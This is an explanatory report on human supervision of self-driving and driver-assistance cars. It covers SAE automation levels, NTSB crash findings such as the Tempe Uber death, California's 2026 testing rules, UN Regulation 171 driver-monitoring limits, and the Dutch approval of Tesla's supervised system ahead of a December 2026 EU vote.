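# Human supervision of self-driving cars and the deaths attributed to lapses in it

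## What the human supervisor of an automated car has to do

Many cars on sale today can steer, brake and keep their distance from the traffic ahead, but they still need a human supervisor. The supervisor has to watch the road and the automation continuously, ready to take over at any moment without waiting for a request. Some supervisors are customers in their own cars, using products such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Others are employees in test vehicles on public roads, whose companies are working out what their software cannot yet handle.

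Since 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, has found in a series of cases that the supervisor of an automated car stopped watching and somebody died. The dead include customers at the wheel, people in other vehicles, and a woman who was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. These deaths raise the question of how the requirements for supervision differ between road trials and cars on sale. They also raise the question of whether the supervisors neglected a job that most people can do, or whether most people can't keep up continuous watching. The NTSB leans towards the view that most people can't. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an overview of its automation cases, describes humans as "poor monitors of automation" and cites decades of research in several industries.

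### Who must be watching the road?

The industry sorts automated cars by "levels" defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard. The federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels. For a supervisor, the levels differ mainly in who must watch the road while the feature is on.

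| Level | What the car does while the feature is on | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | The car, with a person ready to respond to a request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot go on | The car alone |
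| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | The car alone |

A Level 2 system recognises only some of what happens on the road, and the driver has to supply the rest. (SAE International gives the name "driver assistance" to Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". The NTSB and many others call Level 2 driver assistance as well.)

Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems because the car does the whole driving task. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. At Level 3, the person behind the wheel may stop watching but must be able to resume steering or braking when the car requests it, which is called a takeover. SAE International compares the request to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. They should also react to obvious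 mechanical trouble such as a burst tyre, but are not expected to notice less obvious faults, such as the glass falling out of a side mirror. At Level 4 the occupant can be asleep. If the motorway ends and the occupant does not wake, the car must stop safely by itself.

Manufacturers assign levels to individual features rather than whole cars, based on what they intend each feature to do. According to SAE International, there is no complete test for a level, and poor performance by the car or the person does not automatically change it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the person expected to take over when needed. One car can offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a parking garage, so the driver has to know which is on.

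### Why a Level 4 prototype still has a supervisor

A finished Level 4 car needs nobody to watch it within its design domain, but a prototype does. Its developers expect it to make mistakes and run it on public roads partly to find them, so they put an employee in the driver's seat to catch the mistakes until they have grounds to trust the car. SAE International explicitly classes such a car as Level 4 because the level follows the intended product. The Uber car in Tempe was a prototype of this kind. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes its system as Level 4 in intent, yet the car's safety depended on the person at the wheel.

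An employee in a Level 4 prototype and a customer in a Level 2 car have much the same watching to do, so the level number is a poor guide to how closely either must watch. The bigger difference between them is that a company can choose its employees, train them, limit their shifts and review video of their work. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers the training of these employees but not the testing of Level 1 and 2 features. In *AVSC test driver best practices*, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, asks for much the same training, which should be thorough and cover the system, its design domain and control of the vehicle.

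A customer gets an owner's manual. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) quotes Ford's manual for the Mustang Mach-E: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." This describes the duty accurately but gives the owner no practice in carrying it out.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

Suppose a driver is going home on a highway at 70 mph with a Level 2 system on. A van has broken down in the lane ahead, and the car is not slowing. To prevent a crash the driver has to get through five steps, any of which can go wrong:

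1. Watch. The driver is looking at the navigation screen, so the van never comes into view.
2. Notice. The driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is on tomorrow's meeting, and the van does not register.
3. Understand. The driver sees the van and takes it to be moving, or sees that it has stopped and assumes that the car has detected it too.
4. Decide. The driver realises that the car is not slowing, and gives it another second to see whether it will.
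5. Act. The driver's foot is flat on the floor and has to find the brake, or it finds the accelerator, or it presses too gently.

At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres per second, so it goes more than 60 metres during a two-second delay at any of these steps.

The list follows SAE International fairly closely. SAE describes driving as detecting, recognising and classifying an object, preparing a response, and carrying it out. Someone driving by hand who sees a stopped van brakes, but a supervisor also has to predict what the car will do before responding. If the car has braked correctly a hundred times before, waiting a moment longer will seem reasonable.

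Drivers have always glanced away to check a road sign or tune the radio, and SAE International accepts that a person can monitor the road properly without looking at it every instant. A standard that requires drivers to supervise "continuously" therefore has to specify how long a glance away may last and how many may occur in a row, which the phrase "eyes on the road" does not do.

### Takeover on request and silent failure

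The car starts some takeovers. When a Level 3 system is about to leave its design domain or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request and can then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. The alert more or less replaces the first two steps. A Level 2 system may also sound an alarm, but the driver cannot count on any grace period. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver-support feature loses a camera, shows a message and switches itself off at the same moment.

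A silent failure is an error by the automation that comes with no warning, so only a person who is watching can catch it. Failing to slow for the stopped van is a realistic example. BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. In the 2022 Mach-E, Ford designed this function not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The driver sees no sign of a problem, because the car holds its lane and speed as usual. Automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function, might still step in, but Ford did not expect the current generation of such systems to do so reliably for a stationary vehicle at high speed in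 the dark.

SAE International's definition of "system failure" covers malfunctions but excludes momentary lapses that come from the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. If a buyer or regulator asks how often a system fails, the manufacturer may therefore answer truthfully yet leave out the lapses the supervisor is there to catch.

In a mixed case, people also come to expect a warning, but it does not arrive. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reported for the Associated Press that NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. For a driver who has learned to wait for the alert, this is a silent failure, because the system doesn't prompt them to take over.

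Quick responses to alerts are weak evidence of good supervision, because a person can answer every alert within a second and still fail to stop the car from hitting a van.

### Customers, safety operators, monitors and remote staff

The customer and the safety operator both sit in the driver's seat with the wheel and pedals within reach, so either can complete all five steps. "Safety operator" here means someone employed to supervise a test vehicle from inside it. Some rules use "test driver" or "safety driver", and SAE International's testing guidance uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver", an unfortunate name because it suggests someone who waits for a request. The operator often has extra duties. According to the NTSB, Uber's operators in 2018 had to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and also log unusual events on a tablet. Hovering shortens the last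 step, but logging interferes with the first because it takes the operator's eyes off the road.

A passenger-seat monitor is an employee who watches from the front passenger seat with nobody behind the wheel. Tesla used such monitors when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. By August 2026 the fleet appeared to be running without supervision, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. A monitor can watch, notice and understand as well as a safety operator can. Acting is the difficulty, because in an ordinary car that seat has no steering wheel or brake pedal, and the monitor can do only what the company's stop controls allow. SAE International's vocabulary fits this person badly: anyone who can operate the car from somewhere other than the driver's seat counts as a "remote driver", even inside the vehicle.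 (Some test teams seat a second employee there to take notes while a safety operator stays at the wheel. That arrangement keeps a full set of controls in human reach.)

Remote staff do one of two jobs, which SAE International distinguishes. A remote assistant advises a driverless car when it gets stuck, but the car still does all the driving. If the car stops for an object in its lane, for example, the assistant might look through its cameras, see an empty bag and tell it to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time over a wireless link. A remote assistant who waits for calls isn't fully supervising the car, because that requires watching continuously. If the car misjudges a pedestrian and never asks for help, the assistant has no reason to be looking. When SAE International revised its testing guidance in 2020, it left out remote test drivers, saying too little was known about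 this type of testing.

### What the NTSB and NHTSA each do

NHTSA is one of two federal agencies with easily confused names that appear in almost every American case. It is part of the Department of Transportation and has legal power over vehicles. It writes the safety standards, reviews complaints, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. It does not approve a vehicle before a company builds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains that manufacturers certify their own compliance and that NHTSA can order or encourage a recall afterwards.

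The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation and cannot order changes. It investigates selected crashes, publishes its findings and recommends changes to regulators, states and companies. In 2020 it recommended a federal performance standard for driver monitoring systems, which infer whether a driver is attentive. In March 2026 it still described the need for one as urgent.

The NTSB and NHTSA can investigate the same crash for different reasons. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that the NTSB found within weeks that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed. NHTSA was also examining the crash, while its separate investigation of the missing low-visibility alerts could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Relying on the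 driver's first account would have misclassified this death, which is a reason to wait for the vehicle's data before blaming either the software or a lapse in supervision.

An NTSB investigation normally takes 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, and ends with a statement of "probable cause", which is the agency's judgement, based on the evidence, of what caused the crash. In major cases the five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the wording (NTSB, 2024). Other agencies may help with the investigation but take no part in determining the probable cause.

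The "probable cause" in an NTSB finding need not be the only cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB may find "one or more" probable causes, and its statements usually also list contributing factors. After a BlueCruise crash in San Antonio in 2024, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond to a stationary vehicle because of distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It listed the inability of the car's own systems to detect and respond to that vehicle as a contributing factor, so quoting only the probable cause omits the car's part in the crash.

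Probable cause also does not mean legal fault. Under its regulations, the NTSB does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Courts decide those separately, and federal law bars the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the crash.

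## Setting the rules for supervised road trials

Before a prototype goes onto public roads with a safety operator, someone has to decide who may do the job, what training they need, whether a second person rides along, how long a shift lasts, and how to check that the operator is watching. The NTSB notes that no federal rule requires companies to manage the risks of such trials, so in the United States these decisions fall to the states and the companies.

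California regulates supervised road trials in the most detail. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some applied at once and others later, but all the testing rules are now in force. Police have been able to issue companies with notices of traffic violations since 1 July. The new monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August if counted from the day of adoption.

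The rules are strict about who may supervise a car and how far it must travel under supervision before the driver's seat can be empty, but they do much less to make sure the supervisor is paying attention.

### Who may supervise, and with what training

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers prototypes intended to reach Level 3 or above. A company testing a Level 2 feature does not need a permit under these rules, even if its employees must supervise the car just as closely.

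The safety operator (California's term is "test driver") must be an employee, a contractor or someone else the company has authorised. The company gives the DMV the person's name and licence number, and the DMV issues a permit for that individual. To qualify, the person must:

- have held a valid driving licence for the past three years;
- have no more than one violation point on their record;
- not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone;
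- have had no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years;
- have completed the company's training programme.

The company must also enrol its operators in a state scheme that alerts employers to changes in a driving record, and immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. The DMV has enforced similar rules before. The developer Pony.ai lost its permit over safety violations involving its test drivers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

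All of these checks concern how someone drives by hand. A clean record is some evidence of care but little evidence that a person can watch a car drive itself for an afternoon, so a lot depends on the training. California requires an experienced operator to teach the trainee, behind the wheel, what the system can and cannot do. The trainee must also take a defensive driving course that includes practice in recovering from dangerous situations. The instruction must match the trainee's experience to the technical maturity of the system.

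The company sends the DMV a course outline, but the state sets no minimum hours and no examination. The company itself certifies that the operator is competent.

The requirement to match an operator's experience to the prototype's maturity is sensible for early prototypes, which make frequent and strange mistakes. A mature prototype makes fewer mistakes, but this also makes it harder to supervise in one way, because the operator has to stay ready through much longer stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

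The new rules also reworded the operator's basic duty. The 2024 text, in the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, required the operator to be either physically controlling the car or actively monitoring it and able to take over. The 2026 text replaces the first option with having "situational awareness" of the system and the car in relation to their surroundings. Read alone, the new wording seems to allow an operator to be aware without being ready to take over. The definition of a test driver elsewhere in the rules mostly excludes that reading, because under it the person is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes all of these as essential. A company writing its own instructions would do better to copy the definition than the reworded duty.

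### A second person, working hours and attention

California requires one person in the car. Its Article 3.7 does not require a second employee, a camera on the operator or any other check on attention. For light vehicles, it also does not limit shifts or require breaks.

Operators of heavy vehicles must follow the hours-of-service rules for commercial drivers, which the California State Assembly summarises as 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working window. These limits are a weak safeguard for operators because they were written for people who are driving, and steering a truck gives a person something to do. An operator could comply fully and still spend far longer watching than anyone should. The same regulation requires a company to explain how it will prevent fatigue in its remote drivers, but not in the operator in the seat.

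The main reason to have a second person in the car is to divide the work. One employee can watch the road while the other records what the software did, and the second may also notice if the first picks up a phone. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the one who remained, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's report on the NTSB's findings about the Tempe crash. But a second person costs another salary, and the two may talk to each other or each assume that the other is watching. The arrangement works only if the company assigns one of them by name to watch the road.

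For help with these gaps, companies can look to two industry documents, SAE International's testing guidance (J3018) and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on selecting, training and overseeing safety operators. Both are voluntary, so anything a company adopts from them on shifts, breaks or a second person is binding only if a regulator writes it into a permit.

An organiser therefore has to set some numbers without much help from the law. At a minimum, the trial plan should state how long an operator may watch without a break, how long the break must be, and how much video of operators a manager will review each week. It should also state what happens when the video shows someone looking away, because otherwise reviewing it may change very little.

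### From a safety operator to an empty seat

California now requires companies to go through three phases: testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, meaning operation outside a test programme. In each testing phase, the car must cover a minimum distance in autonomous mode on public roads. The figures below come from Article 3.7 and from California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

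| Vehicle | Miles with a safety operator | Miles without one, before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy goods vehicle (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light vehicle that keeps a driver (Level 3) | 50,000 | None |

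The scheme now includes heavy trucks. California previously barred autonomous vehicles of this weight, and the DMV had been working on a way to allow them since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters.

For a light vehicle, 50,000 miles is not a long trial. At an average of 25 mph it takes 2,000 hours, so twenty cars running eight hours a day would finish in under two weeks. According to the California State Assembly, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, a little over half of them with an operator on board.

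Driving 50,000 miles can expose common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 200,000 miles on average, and these mistakes occur independently, there is about a 78% chance that none will occur in that distance. The rules partly address this by requiring the miles to cover the whole operational design domain and the company to submit its collisions, hard braking and system failures from the previous year for the DMV to assess. But they set no maximum number of failures, so the mileage is only a minimum requirement and the decision depends on the DMV's judgement.

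A company with a driverless testing permit may also have to put a safety operator back in the car. It needs the DMV's approval to add a new area or type of road, or to raise the car's top speed by more than 15 mph. To apply, it must have driven 25,000 miles with a safety operator across the relevant domain, or 250,000 for a heavy vehicle. Whatever one thinks of the figures, the principle seems right to me, because experience in one setting is limited evidence of how a car will perform in another.

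### What the company must report

Until this year, California required companies to report every "disengagement", which included each time a safety operator switched the system off because safe driving required it. Companies now report monthly instead on miles driven, hard braking by the automated system, and each time an operator took over in response to a "system failure", defined as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

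The California DMV argues that disengagement counts mixed real faults with routine and precautionary takeovers, and so gave little insight into safety. The argument has some merit, because a company that expects to be judged on its takeovers has a reason to discourage cautious ones, even though a trial needs them.

However, the change makes supervision harder to judge. Suppose a prototype fails to slow for a cyclist and the operator brakes in time. The company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and the software merely misjudged the situation. The DMV could reply that the definition includes degraded performance, but the wording is open to dispute. The hard-braking report would not include the event either, because it covers braking by the automated system, not the operator. Both reports could therefore omit a silent failure that the operator caught, although it is the best available evidence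 that supervision is working. Companies should log every takeover internally, including those they don't have to report to the state.

Companies must give the DMV the same crash reports that they send to NHTSA, and must continue to do so even if NHTSA drops its own requirement. The car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The rule does not require video of the operator, which investigators would need to establish where the person was looking.

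### Who gives permission, and who can withdraw it

A company applies to the DMV for a two-year permit, shows that it can pay $5 million in damages, and certifies its operators. It must first have tested the car under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use. Since April it must also describe its "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

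The rules list 14 elements of a safety case, ten of which apply to trials with an operator. They include testing methods, cybersecurity and the company's system for managing safety. None explicitly mentions the operator's attention. A careful company could cover it under safety management, and the DMV could ask about it, but an applicant could address all ten elements without explaining how it will notice that an operator has stopped watching.

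The DMV must approve an application that is "sufficient" and meets the requirements. The law firm Covington points out that the DMV decides what is sufficient and that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk" either.

The DMV used to be able only to suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also restrict the company's fleet size, area or hours, or order it to put an operator or support staff back in the car. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before a suspension, but must act immediately if the testing poses an imminent hazard. Smaller sanctions are useful because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole programme over evidence that a few operators were inattentive.

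### Arizona, Texas, Britain and Germany

Arizona, where the Tempe crash happened, requires much less. Its 2021 statute lets a company test with a licensed human driver without first getting a California-style permit. A company that wants to remove the driver must file a statement with the state's transport department certifying that it meets the legal conditions, along with a plan for dealing with the police.

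Texas has moved partly towards prior approval. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, so it does little to govern trials with an operator at the wheel. The two states' lighter rules have attracted business. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California had lost considerable ground to them in autonomous trucking.

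For automated vehicle trials, Britain relies on a code of practice that is guidance, not law. A company needs no special trial permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and if a driver or operator, inside or outside it, is ready and able to take over. Under the code, the company should prepare a safety case and publish a version of it.

Section 1i of Germany's Road Traffic Act allows a trial only if the Federal Motor Transport Authority has licensed the test vehicle and someone monitors it permanently. The driver monitors functions that still need a driver, and a technical supervisor who is present on site monitors fully autonomous ones. A legal duty to monitor the vehicle does not by itself keep that person alert.

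### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) made six recommendations about trials, three of which (H-19-48, H-19-49 and H-19-51) addressed whether operators were paying attention.

| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require companies that test on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open |
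| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including whether the company monitors operators adequately | Open |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Not listed as closed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before granting permits | Not listed as closed |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both Arizona measures | Closed, December 2020 |
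| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish introducing a safety management system | Closed, April 2024 |

The statuses come from the NTSB's overview and from NHTSA's published list of open recommendations. The two closed recommendations were for an association to pass on a message and for one company to finish an internal reform. Uber has since sold its self-driving unit to another developer. The four recommendations that would change what governments require of a trial are still open after seven years.

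California's new rules go further in some respects than the NTSB asked, because they require a safety case and let the DMV consult outside experts. But they do not expressly require a plan for operator inattention, which the NTSB wanted Arizona to require.

### Should a trial need approval at all?

NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB in a letter that it declined because developers had not agreed on how to evaluate safety information about automated driving, and because it considered voluntary publication the best and quickest way to achieve both transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus.

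Others object to the discretion that approval gives to officials. When California was drafting an earlier set of rules, a coalition warned in comments published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*, that making vague voluntary guidelines compulsory could catch out companies acting in good faith. Approval can also delay testing. Covington notes that even changing the days on which a driverless test car operates can trigger a new application, with more mileage and paperwork. A company that finds one state too slow can test in another, which moves the risk without reducing it.

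On the other hand, voluntary reporting has been tried enough to judge, and the results are poor. According to the NTSB, many of the reports companies submitted lack meaningful safety information, and NHTSA does not evaluate them. Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB's board, said that "there's a big difference between the words 'should,' 'encourage to' and 'shall,'" as quoted in FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Approval also happens before anyone is hurt, whereas an investigation or a recall usually follows a crash or a complaint. The pedestrians and other drivers who share the road with a prototype never agreed to the trial, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check the plan.

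Not everyone in the industry opposes approval. An executive at Kodiak AI, which develops autonomous trucks, told CCJ that California's rules let innovation proceed under strong state oversight. Some opponents think the rules are too permissive, including the California Teamsters, a union that has threatened to sue.

NHTSA's objection is serious when applied to software but much weaker when applied to supervision. The California DMV concedes that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it lets each company choose its standards and defend them. But an official does not need an agreed theory of machine perception to ask how long an operator watches without a break, whether a camera records the operator's face, who reviews the video, and how many operators the company has removed from duty as a result. A regulator could require these answers now, at little cost, while the argument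 about how to judge the software continues.

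## Setting the rules for cars sold to the public

Customers, unlike safety operators, don't work shifts under a manager, so rules for cars sold to the public have to apply mainly to the car. They can specify what its driver monitoring system must detect, how soon it must warn the driver, and what the car must do if the driver ignores the warnings. European regulators set such requirements and check a system before it goes on sale, while American regulators set none and can act only afterwards.

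### The United States: no standard, but a power to recall

A customer who switches on a Level 2 system is still the driver under state traffic law, so the usual rules on phones, alcohol and careless driving apply. The customer needs only an ordinary licence and does not have to take any training.

Manufacturers have similar freedom, because no federal standard governs driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. A company may use a camera, a sensor in the steering wheel or nothing at all, and it decides how long a driver may look away before the car gives a warning. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to research driver monitoring and to start writing a rule if the research supported one. NHTSA was still doing research in March 2026, when the NTSB called federal oversight of these systems insufficient.

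NHTSA can still use its recall power if a system has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In 2016 guidance, NHTSA warned that a system could be defective if its manufacturer had not guarded against foreseeable misuse, including by drivers who stop paying attention. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over the way Autopilot checked that drivers were attentive, following an investigation into this kind of misuse.

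A recall can address problems that nobody thought to write a standard for. But it binds only one manufacturer, which designs the remedy itself, and it sets no numerical requirement for other companies.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos cannot show how common this is, because nobody counted the drivers who were awake. NHTSA has no numerical performance standard that it could check a car against on a test track, so it has to build a case that the monitoring is defective.

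### UN Regulation 171: how long a driver may look away

In Europe a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a Level 2 system. The main rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force in September 2024 and calls these products "driver control assistance systems". UNECE is the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations for countries that have agreed to recognise one another's approvals. The regulation puts duties only on the manufacturer, while national traffic law still sets the driver's duties.

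The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. It must judge the eyes mainly by the direction of gaze, which in practice requires a camera. Looking at the dashboard does not count as looking at the road. If the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away, the car must give a series of warnings. The table shows the latest each step may begin under the original text, in seconds from the start of the lapse, at speeds above 10 km/h.

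| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 (10 if the eyes are on the road) | 5 |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 15 (or 20) | 8 |
| Order to take control at once | No fixed time | 13 |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 25 (or 30) | 18 |

A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip to a later step. If it uses all the time allowed, a car at 70 mph will travel about 155 metres before the first request to look up, and more than 550 metres before it starts to stop itself. The sequence can save a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but it does little for one who looks at a phone for four seconds while the car approaches a stationary van.

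Repeated short glances are harder to regulate. Under the regulation, a driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds, if that is long enough in the circumstances. A driver could therefore read a long message over several short glances. To prevent this, the manufacturer must have a strategy for dealing with repeated short glances away from the road, but the regulation sets no limit on their number. According to the regulation, current monitoring also cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

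The rules also require the system to be off each time the car starts. It can become active only if the driver is belted in and the car can monitor the driver. The car must have automatic emergency braking. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one emergency stop, the system must lock itself out until the car is restarted.

The manufacturer must also explain, free of charge and in non-technical language, what the system can and cannot do. It may not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities. The regulation states that neither it nor the approval authority can guarantee that anyone will read or understand this material.

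### How approval works, and what happens after it

The manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority. The manufacturer must describe the system's limits and justify why any that the car cannot detect for itself are safe. The authority audits the design and the company's safety management, and the system must pass tests on a track and on public roads. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval.

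After the system goes on sale, the manufacturer must tell the authority as soon as practical about any serious crash in which the system was on or had been on within the previous five seconds. A crash is serious if someone needed medical help or if an airbag or similar device deployed. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on distance driven, system failures and the number of times a car began an emergency stop because its driver did not respond.

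That last figure is the closest thing in any of these rules to a count of failed supervision. It excludes every driver who looked up at the first warning, and the regulation does not require the authority to publish it. Still, a rising rate would be an early sign of trouble, and an organiser could ask a supplier for the figure.

The authority can withdraw an approval if production cars do not meet the requirements.

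The original regulation left a gap for cars that allow hands-free driving, and amendments have been filling it. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UN working party in January endorsed rules that would let a car begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver confirming it. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The Council, which campaigns for safer roads, considers the change risky. It makes supervision harder because a driver who doesn't have to confirm an overtaking manoeuvre may not start checking the mirrors until the car is already moving out.

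Another set of proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for the working party's May 2026 session, would revise the rules for how cars detect that a driver has disengaged.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system allows hands-free driving on ordinary roads as well as motorways, which goes beyond what Regulation 171 permits. RDW therefore used Article 39, an exemption in EU law for technology that does not fit the existing rules. The applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as those rules require.

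RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the car warns them and eventually disables the system temporarily.

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority based its approval on more than 1,000 test runs of its own and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared that data with data from recent Teslas without the system. For now, it also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

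RDW adds that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas have since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, so one would expect only about 0.1 deaths over that distance even without any driver assistance. RDW also does not define "relevant" or say for how much of the distance the system was on. In one of its two explanations, RDW calls the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in the other "at least as safe".

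Outsiders can't easily check RDW's safety review because the agency kept it confidential at Tesla's request (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). RDW says the law limits its disclosure of manufacturers' commercially sensitive information. That is a fair reason to withhold source code, but a weaker one for withholding how often the monitoring failed to detect a distracted driver.

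The Finnish transport agency paid more attention to the driver when it looked at the same approval. Traficom (2026) took a positive view of the system overall but described active monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's main means of managing risk. It pointed out that taking over requires an extra step from hands-free drivers, because they must first find a wheel that may already be turning. Tesla's own manual warns that the car may suddenly make mistakes, and the system can act faster than a person can react. The driver therefore has to anticipate errors as well as respond to them, which is demanding for someone whose hands are off the wheel.

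Another objection was that drivers could set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. That allows 120 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit, so a car would travel 67 metres during a two-second delay instead of 44. Tesla argued that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic, and that drivers need some flexibility when the system misreads a sign. Traficom accepted that the feature helps in such cases but noted that it also permits deliberate speeding.

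### Where the EU decision stands

Tesla has since made several concessions. On 4 November, RDW approved cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10% and resetting it to zero each time the car starts, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Tesla also renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the attention warnings come earlier, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, written for a German technology site.

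EU member states may vote on the exemption on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France at first said it would oppose the system, but announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads. Germany had earlier said it would support approval if Tesla changed the system's name and capped the speed margin at 10%.

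The result is uncertain. Twelve states, most recently Italy, have recognised the Dutch approval, but most of them are small. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands together have only about half of the EU's population, so Tesla needs a good deal of support elsewhere. Jakobi also describes a letter from the European Commission saying that all parties still considered technical changes necessary. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said a vote was possible on 15 December.

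If the states approve, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. The Commission must then adapt the general rules to the technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years, and other manufacturers could use the technology too. If the states reject the system, the national approvals lapse after six months. The vote will help decide how closely European law expects customers of any manufacturer to supervise hands-free driving.

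### Distraction warnings in all new European cars

A separate EU law applies whether or not any automation is on. Since 7 July 2026 every new car sold in the EU has needed an advanced driver distraction warning, which newly approved models had needed since July 2024. Under Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, the car must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone or their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h or more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h.

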